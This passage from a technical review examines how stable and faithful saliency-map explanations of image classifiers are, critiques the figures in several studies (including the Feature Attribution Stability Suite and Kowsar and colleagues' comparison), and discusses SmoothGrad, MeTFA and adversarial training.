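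An attacker can make such changes in many directions. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026) show in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* that a classifier with $C$ classes has at most $C-1$ independent directions in which a very small change noticeably affects its output probabilities. With 1,000 classes and 150,528 input values, that leaves at least 149,529 independent directions in which such a change barely affects the output. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest can be at right angles to the one that changes the prediction fastest.

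The map can still change a lot in these flat directions because the model's function is curved. Take a class score that depends on two pixels:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+50\,x_2^2, \qquad \nabla f=(1,\;100\,x_2).$$

At $x_2=0$ the gradient is $(1,0)$, so only the first pixel appears to matter. If $x_2$ increases to 0.02, the score rises by only 0.02, but the gradient becomes $(1,2)$, so the second pixel now seems twice as important as the first. With a curvature a hundred times lower (0.5 instead of 50), the gradient would be $(1,\,0.02)$, and the map would hardly change.

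The same thing happens with any smooth function. Write $g$ for the gradient at $x$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. For a small change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)\approx g+H\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is at right angles to $g$, the term $g\cdot\delta$ is zero. The score then changes with the square of $\delta$, while the map changes in proportion to $\delta$. For a small $\delta$ the square is much smaller, so the map can change noticeably before the score does. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues also traced manipulated explanations to the geometry of the network's function. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces, but many joints close together have an effect similar to curvature.

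Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network and do not conclude that the methods are broken. Likewise, both gradients in the two-pixel example are correct. Bhusal and colleagues found that changing the network through adversarial training, which teaches it to keep its prediction under small changes meant to fool it, made gradient maps more stable under random noise. However, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) found that most methods gave unstable explanations even when the model was robust.

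Averaging over noisy copies also limits the effect of curvature. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz ratio that falls as the noise gets wider and does not depend on the number of pixels.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Attacks show the worst case, but doctors and engineers are more likely to encounter slightly rotated or compressed images. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested such alterations on about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes). They used four networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16) and four explanation methods (Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME).

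Each image went through five alterations:

- rotation by 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
- an increase in brightness by half
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, where brightness runs from 0 to 1
- JPEG compression at quality 40.

The maps were compared only if the network predicted the same class before and after the alteration, because a different prediction justifies a different map.

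The combined score is the average of SSIM, rank correlation, and the overlap of the top 100 values. Each map has 150,528 values, three per pixel. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar convert the rank correlation to a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging. The table gives their ImageNet results, with the rank correlation converted back to its original scale.

| Method | SSIM | Converted rank correlation | Original rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Combined score |
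|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The order was the same on the other two datasets, and Grad-CAM came first for every combination of dataset and network. Its combined score was 0.717 on CIFAR-10 and 0.671 on COCO.

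The converted correlations make maps look more similar than they are, because two unrelated maps score 0.5. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved, but its correlation before conversion was only 0.16. An overlap of 0.060 means Integrated Gradients kept roughly 11 of its top 100 values. This is a small share, but two random maps would have fewer than one value in common.

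SSIM can also overstate a map's stability, because the suite rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1, and a few extreme pixels then leave the rest almost flat. If two maps have the same average in a patch but vary within it in unrelated ways, with a standard deviation of 0.01, their SSIM there is still about 0.82 with the suite's constants. Integrated Gradients often produces a few extreme pixels, so part of its SSIM of 0.706 may come from almost flat areas.

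LIME's low score reflects both its sensitivity to changes in the image and its sampling noise, since its map also changes between runs on the same image. A second run on the unaltered image would have shown how much of the difference was sampling noise. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how far down the list a ranking stays reliable despite such randomness. The top-100 overlap is also a poor measure for LIME because an average superpixel in the suite covers about 1,500 of the map's values, all of them equal, so the choice of the top 100 is arbitrary.

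### Missing pairs and inconsistent figures

The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports that, for three of the five alterations (the shift, the change in brightness and the compression), fewer than 0.1% of the ImageNet photographs kept their class and so passed the filter. This held for every network. Even with 40,000 photographs, that leaves fewer than 40 pairs per condition, yet the main text gives 553 as the smallest number of pairs in any condition.

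The averages are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 63.3% of ImageNet pairs passed the filter on average, but its own table of ranges rules this out. The highest share in any condition was 88.1% for rotation, 94.4% for noise, 11.7% for compression, 9.0% for brightness and 0.6% for the shift, and these five maximums average only 41%. The supplement's figures show that 63.3% is the average for rotation and noise alone, and that the average over all five alterations is about 25%.

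The low shares are hard to believe. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black border left by the shift confuses the networks. But rotation also leaves black corners, and 36% to 68% of the ImageNet photographs kept their predicted class after it. Training on ImageNet usually includes random crops, so a shift of 20 pixels should rarely change the prediction. A processing error seems more likely than such extreme sensitivity.

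The combined scores also conflict with the supplement. LIME's ImageNet score is 0.332, but the twenty scores that should make up this average range from 0.340 to 0.570. The next table compares the published scores with averages calculated from the supplement. Rotation and noise have their own columns because enough pairs passed the filter for both.

| Method | Published score | Average of all 20 conditions | Rotation only | Noise only |
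|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. There is weaker support for the paper's claim that the choice of method matters much more than the choice of network. The paper compares an average gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with a largest difference of 0.09 between networks, but in the supplement, Grad-CAM's scores on CIFAR-10 differ by 0.16 between ConvNeXt-Tiny and ResNet-50.

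The ImageNet results also deserve more weight than the CIFAR-10 and COCO results. For CIFAR-10, the networks classified enlarged thumbnails into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For COCO, each network got a new output layer for 80 classes, and the paper doesn't mention training it. If the layer was untrained, the predicted classes and the filter were arbitrary.

### Rotation and the coarse grid

A rotation by 15 degrees moves an object 80 pixels from the centre of the image by about 21 pixels. A faithful map should turn with the object. The paper doesn't describe turning the original map by the same angle before comparing it with the new one, so the test marks the correct map as unstable and gives a better score to one that stays in place. Gajjar's project page, *FASS.app*, lists a step called aligning the inputs but doesn't explain it.

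Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that rotation disturbs explanations more than noise does, so tests that use only noise overestimate stability. This doesn't follow if the maps weren't aligned before they were compared, because a perfectly faithful method would also seem less stable under rotation than under noise.

The lack of alignment also favours Grad-CAM, because a 21-pixel displacement is less than one cell of its 7 by 7 grid on ResNet-50. The same displacement is enough that the fine detail in an Integrated Gradients map no longer lines up at all.

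Adding noise doesn't move anything in the image, so the noise results avoid this problem. Grad-CAM still scores higher than Integrated Gradients, 0.88 to 0.67, which is the suite's best evidence that Grad-CAM is stable. But a map enlarged from such a coarse grid is smooth by construction. Averaging the Integrated Gradients map over the same grid before the comparison would show how much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its low resolution alone.

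### When the map should change

The suite's filter checks only whether the predicted class stays the same, so a pair would pass even if the probability of that class fell from 0.9 to 0.3, a limitation that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge. Even if the probability holds steady, the model may be basing its decision on different features.

Suppose a ship classifier's class score equals the stronger of two pieces of evidence, one from the hull and one from the water. In one photograph, the hull evidence is 0.81 and the water evidence is 0.80, so the score is 0.81. In a slightly altered copy, the hull evidence drops to 0.79 and the water evidence stays the same, so the score becomes 0.80. The decision is the same and the score has barely changed, but it now depends on the water. The gradient map correctly switches from the hull to the water, but every measure in this section would rate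 the map as unstable.

Shapley values for the same two photographs hardly change, because they measure the effect of removing whole parts, which is nearly the same in both. With a score of zero when both parts are missing, the values are 0.41 for the hull and 0.40 for the water in the original, and 0.395 and 0.405 in the copy. A deletion test would also score the two gradient maps nearly equally. On the original photograph, the deletion AUC (lower is better) is 0.60 for removing the hull first and 0.61 for removing the water first. The change in the gradient map, though real, therefore hardly matters to someone who wants to know which parts the classifier could do without.

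Agarwal and colleagues argue that a map should change when the model's behaviour does, even if the predicted class stays the same. In their example, a small network puts a set of nearby points in the same class, but its internal values for some of them are closer to those typical of the other class. One of their measures therefore divides the change in the map by the change in internal values, so a large change in the map counts as less unstable if the internal values also change a lot. However, internal values can change in ways that don't affect the class score, and the measure would then understate the instability of a map that changed for no good reason.

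Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable a map should be depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for faults may want to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that matters in one image and not in the next. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images, such as a disease, needs the evidence that the model uses consistently. They argue that a map for this second purpose may need to be more stable than the model itself.

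### Maps from retrained networks

Stability under retraining needs a different test, in which the image stays the same. Re Depaolini and Hasson ran one on six of their networks for predicting authenticity ratings. For each network, they kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained ten new output parts, each with a different random start and data split. They then compared the ten Grad-CAM maps for each test image.

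| Network | Correlation between maps | Overlap of the top 5% of pixels | Correlation between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

The ten versions of DenseNet161 made more similar predictions than those of VGG16, but their maps differed much more. An overlap of 0.41 means that two versions had only about 58% of their top pixels in common. Even maps with a correlation of 0.99 in the table did not share all their top pixels, so the choice of measure matters.

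Full retraining would probably change the maps more. All ten versions shared the fixed layers that produced the feature maps Grad-CAM adds up, so only the weights in the sum and the selection of feature maps could differ. The selection could differ because Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the feature maps that made each version's predictions worse. LIME's maps were less consistent, with top-5% overlaps between 0.39 and 0.52, partly because of its sampling noise.

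Results for a whole dataset may change less after retraining than a map for a single image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* repeated its dataset-wide comparison of models after retraining ResNet50 and InceptionV3 from different random starts, and most of its results stayed highly stable.

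## Must a more stable map be less faithful?

A map can become more stable without becoming less faithful, and sometimes it becomes more faithful. The usual way to stabilize a map is to average it over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Whether averaging makes the map less faithful depends mostly on the size of the image changes whose effects the map is supposed to predict.

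### Two slopes for one function

Take a class score that depends on the brightness $x$ of one pixel:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(100x).$$

The slope swings between −9 and 11. Averaging it over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 multiplies its cosine term by $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011, so the averaged slope stays within 0.11 of 1. At $x = 0$, the exact slope is 11 and the averaged slope is 1.11. The table compares predictions from the two slopes.

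| Increase in $x$ | Actual rise in $f$ | Exact slope predicts | Averaged slope predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 5.5 | 0.556 |

The exact slope predicts better for increases up to about 0.019, roughly five of the 255 brightness steps in an image file, and the averaged slope predicts better beyond that. This doesn't depend much on the starting point. The sine term shifts the rise by at most 0.2, so a step of 0.5 always raises $f$ by between 0.3 and 0.7 (in fact, between 0.47 and 0.53). For the same step, the exact slope predicts a change anywhere from −4.5 to 5.5, depending on the starting point.

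### When averaging improves both

Yeh and colleagues proved two theorems about averaged maps. Write $\bar M(x)$ for the average of the maps $M(z)$ of nearby images $z$, with weights $k(x,z)$ that add up to one. The first theorem concerns max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a small distance:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\bar M, x) \le \int \mathrm{SENS}(M, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

The second concerns infidelity, the mean squared error of the output changes that the map predicts:

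$$\mathrm{INFD}(\bar M, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(M, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

Both constants depend on the errors made when the neighbours' maps are used to predict how the model responds to changes at $x$ itself. $C_1$ is the variation in the model's response across the neighbourhood, divided by the mean square of those errors. It is small if the maps vary much more than the model's response does. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after opposing errors cancel. It is near 0 if some maps overshoot and others undershoot, and 1 if they all err in the same way.

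As printed, the theorem allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt2$, but $C_1$ must be below $1/4$ for the fraction to be positive. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the fraction is also below 1.

For the sine function and a change of 0.5, $C_1$ is about 0.0001 and $C_2$ about 0.0005. The theorem then guarantees that averaging reduces the infidelity to less than a thousandth of its average over the neighbourhood. For an infinitesimal change, $C_1$ is exactly 1 and the theorem does not guarantee any reduction. None is possible, because the exact slope already has an infidelity of zero for such changes.

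Yeh and colleagues also proved a loose converse, that a map far more sensitive than the model's response must have high infidelity on some nearby image. If the model responds almost identically to every tested removal on two similar images, two very different maps can't both predict those responses well.

When a function has more than one input, averaging its gradient can also change which input looks important. Yeh and colleagues give a function of two inputs whose gradient alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in narrow bands. At $(20, 11.9)$ the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the second input seems irrelevant, yet raising it from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The gradient averaged over a wide area is about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts this rise.

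Their experiments on real networks show a smaller gain in faithfulness. They averaged each map over 200 noisy copies of the image and measured infidelity by removing random squares from it. All the maps in the table include multiplication by the pixel values, and lower figures are better.

| Map | CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity | CIFAR-10, infidelity | ImageNet, max-sensitivity | ImageNet, infidelity |
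|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Plain gradient, averaged | 1.15 | 13.94 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 16.03 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged | 0.90 | 15.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Map optimised for square removal | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

On ImageNet, averaging halved the sensitivity and left infidelity almost unchanged. The map built to minimise infidelity did far better on that measure but was the least stable of the five. On handwritten digits, the same kind of map was best on both measures, so improving one property does not always worsen the other. These results are averages over only 50 images.

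### When averaging costs faithfulness

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that how robust a model is determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model gives robust explanations without a loss of faithfulness. If the model isn't robust, smoothing it with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network.

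Part of the disagreement comes from how faithfulness is defined. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) points out that Tan and Tian's measure amounts to closeness to the gradient if the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. By that standard, the exact slope of the sine function at $x = 0$ has no error and the averaged slope is wrong by almost 10. Infidelity instead measures the squared error in predicting how the function's output changes. For an input change of 0.5, that error is about 25 for the exact slope and 0.007 for the averaged one.

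Stability and faithfulness conflict when the model has a threshold that matters at the scale in question. Suppose the score is $\max(x, 0)$ and $x$ is −0.1. Changes smaller than 0.1 have no effect, so the exact slope of 0 is right. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes $x$ above zero 16% of the time, so the slope averaged over this noise is 0.16. As $x$ rises from −0.05 to 0.05, the exact slope jumps from 0 to 1, while the averaged slope rises only from 0.31 to 0.69. The averaged map is therefore more stable here but less faithful for small changes, whether faithfulness is judged against the gradient or by infidelity.

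According to Sarpong and Commey, the real tension is between fidelity at the image itself and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. The threshold example fits this account. But in the sine example, the averaged slope is better even at the image itself if the change is large, so the size of the change matters as well as where fidelity is measured.

### Explaining a substitute model

SmoothGrad's average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, extend this view to other methods. They treat a method that smooths its maps as explaining a substitute model $\tilde f$ in place of $f$. Grad-CAM, for example, works with only part of the network. They define the explanation gap as

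$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \rVert^2 \, dx.$$

The plain gradient uses no substitute, so its gap is zero by definition.

For most methods nobody can write the substitute down, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measure something else. They compute the expected frequency of a map, which is high if the map contains a lot of fine detail:

$$\mathrm{EF}(M) = \int \omega\, S_M(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

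Here $S_M(\omega)$ is the share of the map's variation at spatial frequency $\omega$. The difference from the plain gradient, $|\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f) - \mathrm{EF}(M)|$, then serves as a stand-in for the gap. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | Small ReLU network, frequency | Gap | ResNet-50, frequency | Gap | ViT-B/16, frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
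| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.263 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.017 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.253 | 0.010 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.294 | 0.031 | 0.222 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.041 |

The paper lists Grad-CAM's frequency on ResNet-50 as 1.133, but only 0.133 fits the stated gap. Grad-CAM has the largest gap on both pretrained networks, but SmoothGrad's gap is slightly larger on the small network.

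These figures are weak evidence of a trade-off, because the gap is calculated from the frequency. If a method removes fine detail, its frequency and its gap must add up to the plain gradient's frequency, as 0.133 and 0.130 do for Grad-CAM. Any smoother map would therefore get a larger gap, however well it predicted the model's behaviour. The gap also does not measure whether a map marks the right parts of the image. An upside-down gradient map has the same frequency as the original, so its gap would be zero even though it marks the wrong parts.

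The original definition has a different weakness. It can assign the same gap to a substitute that stays close to $f$ and to one that does not. The sine function's smoothed substitute, $x + 0.0011\sin(100x)$, never differs from $f$ by more than 0.1, yet the squared difference between their slopes averages about 49. A substitute whose slope was wrong by 7 everywhere would have the same gap, but it would mispredict the change in $f$ over a step of 0.5 by 3.5.

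Mehrpanah and colleagues have good reason to care about the lost detail, though. ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and an engineer looking for such weaknesses needs to see the speckle that a smoothed map removes.

### Setting the balance openly

SmoothGrad's noise level affects both stability and faithfulness, but a user can't tell in advance by how much. Tadesse and colleagues instead let the user set a weight for each property. Leaving out a third term that makes neighbouring pixels more alike, their method finds the maps $M_n$ for a set of images $x_n$ that minimise

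$$\lambda_F \sum_n \lVert M_n - \nabla f(x_n) \rVert^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n<n'} s_{nn'} \lVert M_n - M_{n'} \rVert^2,$$

where $s_{nn'}$ is the similarity of two images. The first term keeps each map close to the gradient, and the second keeps the maps of similar images close to each other.

Suppose two nearly identical images have slopes of 11 and −9 for the same pixel, with a similarity of 1. If both weights are 1, the method returns 4.3 and −2.3. Raising $\lambda_R$ to 10 gives 1.5 and 0.5. The user can see how much faithfulness was lost by making the map more stable, at least if faithfulness means closeness to the gradient.

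Tadesse and colleagues found that increasing SmoothGrad's noise level can make maps less faithful without making them more stable. For the function $x^3$, the slope is $3x^2$, and noise of width $\delta$ adds $3\delta^2$ to it everywhere. This moves the maps further from the gradient but leaves the differences between them unchanged, so they are no more stable. For $e^x$, the noise multiplies every slope by $e^{\delta^2/2}$, which makes the maps less faithful and less stable.

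The exponential example is consistent with Yeh and colleagues' first theorem. Their bound uses the slope's average sensitivity over the neighbourhood, which for the exponential is higher than its sensitivity at the image itself. Rescaling the maps before comparing them, as Yeh and colleagues did, would remove this effect. The examples are simple formulas, so they don't show how often SmoothGrad behaves this way on image classifiers.

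### Medians and a noise-tolerant test

Averages are vulnerable to extreme values, which gradients often have. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, use medians in a procedure called MeTFA, which works with any saliency method:

1. Add random noise to the image several times and compute a map for each noisy copy.
2. At each pixel, sort the values and calculate a confidence interval for their median.
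3. Average only the values inside the interval.

With the default of ten maps, the formula drops the lowest value and the two highest at each pixel. MeTFA can also mark the pixels whose median is significantly above or below a chosen threshold and leave the others undecided.

On DenseNet-169, MeTFA reduced the standard deviation of RISE maps under noise from 0.116 to about 0.050. However, MeTFA combines ten maps into one, and giving RISE ten times as many masks would produce some of the same gain. On ResNet-50, MeTFA's standard deviation was only about 6% lower than that of a plain average of the same ten gradient maps.

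Gan and colleagues measured faithfulness on VGG16 as insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, where higher is better. They also introduced a noise-tolerant version, in which they computed the map first and then ran both tests on noisy copies of the image. They evaluated RISE, Score-CAM (which weights feature maps by the class scores they produce when used as masks) and IGOS (which optimises a mask).

| Method | Standard test, original map | Standard test, MeTFA | Noisy test, original map | Noisy test, MeTFA |
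|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.539 | 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.281 |

Score-CAM and RISE did about 7% worse with MeTFA on the standard test, but all three methods did better with it on the noisy one. Gan and colleagues suggest that the original maps pick up details that matter only for the exact image. The result fits the sine example, because a map averaged over a neighbourhood should do better in a test that covers that neighbourhood.

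The size of the gain is less certain. The test divides by the class score of the whole noisy image. The insertion results for RISE and Score-CAM with MeTFA average about 1.29, so partly restored images often scored higher than complete ones. If noise reduces the class score of a few images to nearly zero, those images could dominate the average. The paper also gives two different noise levels for this experiment.

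### Changing the model instead

A smoother model can avoid the conflict between stability and faithfulness. If the curvature of the class score never exceeds $L$ near the image, the gradient can change by at most $Lr$ within a distance $r$, and its prediction of how the score responds to a change $I$ in the image is off by at most $\tfrac12 L \lVert I \rVert^2$. Low curvature therefore limits both instability and infidelity. In a linear model the curvature is zero, so the gradient is perfectly stable and faithful.

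Mehrpanah and colleagues made a network smoother by replacing each ReLU with the function

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big),$$

which rounds off the corner of the ReLU. They trained the small network from scratch with $\beta = 0.9$. The plain gradient's expected frequency fell from 0.390 to 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network. Since this is the network's own gradient, there is no substitute model and no gap.

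Adversarial training is another option, and Yeh and colleagues argue that it should also reduce curvature. They prove that the adversarial training loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties for steep and curved functions. A low loss doesn't guarantee low penalties, so the argument depends on experiments. On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. But infidelity fell to between a fifth and a ninth of its former value for all eight kinds of map, including KernelSHAP, which uses no gradients. This is probably because the robust network's output changes less when pixels are removed, which makes the squared errors smaller for every method.

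Bhusal and colleagues tested adversarial training in more detail. On each of three datasets, they trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with a smoothing block after its first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps. The blur is meant to remove rapid fluctuations inside the network that would otherwise reach the gradient.

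They measured three properties on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. Sparsity is the Gini index of the map, which is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if only one pixel is nonzero. They measured stability under input noise by comparing the maps of clean and noisy images using SSIM. Relative output stability is a variant of relative input stability that divides by the change in the class scores (lower is better). The table shows the results for the plain gradient, along with each network's accuracy.

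| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
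| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under input noise, and the smoothing block made them even more stable under noise. But relative output stability got worse on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that maps from adversarially trained networks can change noticeably even when the output barely changes.

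The measure itself may explain part of this, because it divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which shrinks the denominator. If the map changes by the same amount and the class scores by half as much, the ratio doubles. A sparser map also has more pixels near zero, which relative measures overweight. Reporting the changes in the map and in the class scores separately would show whether the maps became less stable.

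The smoothing block reversed about two thirds of the deterioration on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. In every case, the plain gradient remained slightly worse on this measure than on the ordinary network. Mean and median filters helped more than the Gaussian filter on ImageNette, with values of 2.52 and 2.55. But for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, both were worse than adversarial training without smoothing.

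Faithfulness rose in some cases and fell in others. On ROAD, the removal test that fills holes from neighbouring pixels, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.13 on the ordinary ImageNette network to 0.19 with adversarial training and smoothing (higher is better). The score for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.32 to 0.28. The two scores in each comparison come from different networks, so the changes also reflect how easily each network loses accuracy when pixels are removed.

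The larger drawback is that accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on two datasets and by 26 to 30 on ImageNette. The ImageNette networks also gained little robustness. Under attack, they classified only 12% to 14% of images correctly, while guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. Retraining also doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, because the retrained network may rely on different parts of the image.

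Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. These ratings measure plausibility, and they were higher for the less accurate networks.

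## What do side-by-side comparisons find on faithfulness, stability and cost?

Comparisons of saliency methods agree that none is best on every measure, but they disagree about individual methods, especially Grad-CAM. By 2024, studies had given it contradictory ratings after testing it with different datasets, networks and metrics. In a detailed 2026 comparison, Kowsar and colleagues did not measure how much computation the methods need. In another from the same year, *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues left their two highest-scoring methods out of the stability test because those methods took too long.

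### Do faithful methods also give stable maps?

Kowsar and colleagues tested eleven methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and the image half of CLIP. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets, including CT slices, retinal scans, blood cells and breast ultrasound, and scored only images the network classified correctly. Four of their six metrics are insertion AUC, deletion AUC, infidelity and max-sensitivity. The other two, PIC and AIC, restore the highest-ranked regions to a blurred copy of the image. PIC measures the class probability relative to the original image's, and AIC measures whether the predicted class is right. Each method's overall result is its average rank across the six metrics, so lower is better.

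A method's insertion AUC did not predict its stability. On ImageNet photographs with ViT-Base, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad tied at an average rank of 3.33, although Grad-CAM was less stable, with a max-sensitivity of 0.40 compared with 0.15 (lower is more stable). Grad-CAM's first places on insertion, PIC and AIC offset its lower stability.

The supplement from Kowsar and colleagues lists every method's scores on these photographs. From these scores, the rank correlation between better insertion AUC and better stability across the eleven methods is about −0.1 on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, and 0.1 on CLIP. Eleven methods are too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction, but there is no evidence here that choosing a method for its insertion AUC also gives stable maps.

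Kowsar and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing max-sensitivity with infidelity, but their evidence is weaker. Infidelity hardly differed between methods, ranging from 0.075 to 0.090 on ResNet-50. They had rescaled every map to the range from 0 to 1. Infidelity depends on a map's scale, so this may have made the methods harder to distinguish.

Some of the stability figures are also hard to explain. SmoothGrad was the least stable method on all three networks, although averaging over noisy copies of the image should make a map more stable. On ViT-Base its max-sensitivity was 0.897, compared with 0.336 for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad draws new noise for each map, which could account for part of the difference, but Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad also draws new noise and was the most stable method on that network.

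Occlusion had a max-sensitivity of exactly 0 on ResNet-50, which Kowsar and colleagues attribute to its fixed sliding window. But a fixed procedure still gives different results for different images, and occlusion scored 0.467 on ViT-Base. On the three CT datasets, all with ResNet-50, it scored 0.898, 0.742 and 0. The zeros seem more likely to come from a processing error than from perfect stability, so they are weak evidence that occlusion is the most stable method on ResNet-50.

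### What an average rank hides

Rankings from photographs did not carry over to medical images. In the main table from Kowsar and colleagues, Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 worsened from 2.67 on ImageNet to 7.78 on CT slices. The plain gradient's average rank improved from 8.50 to 4.83, which tied it for first on CT.

The size of Grad-CAM's fall is uncertain because the main table and the supplement give different ranks. The scores in the supplement give Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 on ImageNet, not the main table's 2.67, and about 8.1 on CT. The paper's text and the supplement both show Grad-CAM tied with Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad on ViT-Base, but the main table gives them 2.17 and 5.17, respectively. The supplement is more trustworthy because readers can recalculate its average ranks from the scores beside them.

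The change is clearer in single metrics. Grad-CAM had the highest insertion AUC of the eleven methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 (0.630), but the lowest on two of the three CT datasets (0.316 and 0.392).

The average rank also counts one measurement twice. In the supplement's ImageNet tables, PIC and AIC have identical values for every method, although they are supposed to measure different things. Counting those values once would change Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 from 4.50 to 5.20.

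On the medical images, PIC and AIC often barely differ between methods. For blood cells on ResNet-50, all eleven methods scored between 0.497 and 0.501, so a third of the average rank depends on differences in the third decimal place. In two other medical datasets, ResNet-50 put practically every test image into one class, so the ranking of explanations there is little evidence of how the methods would do on a useful network.

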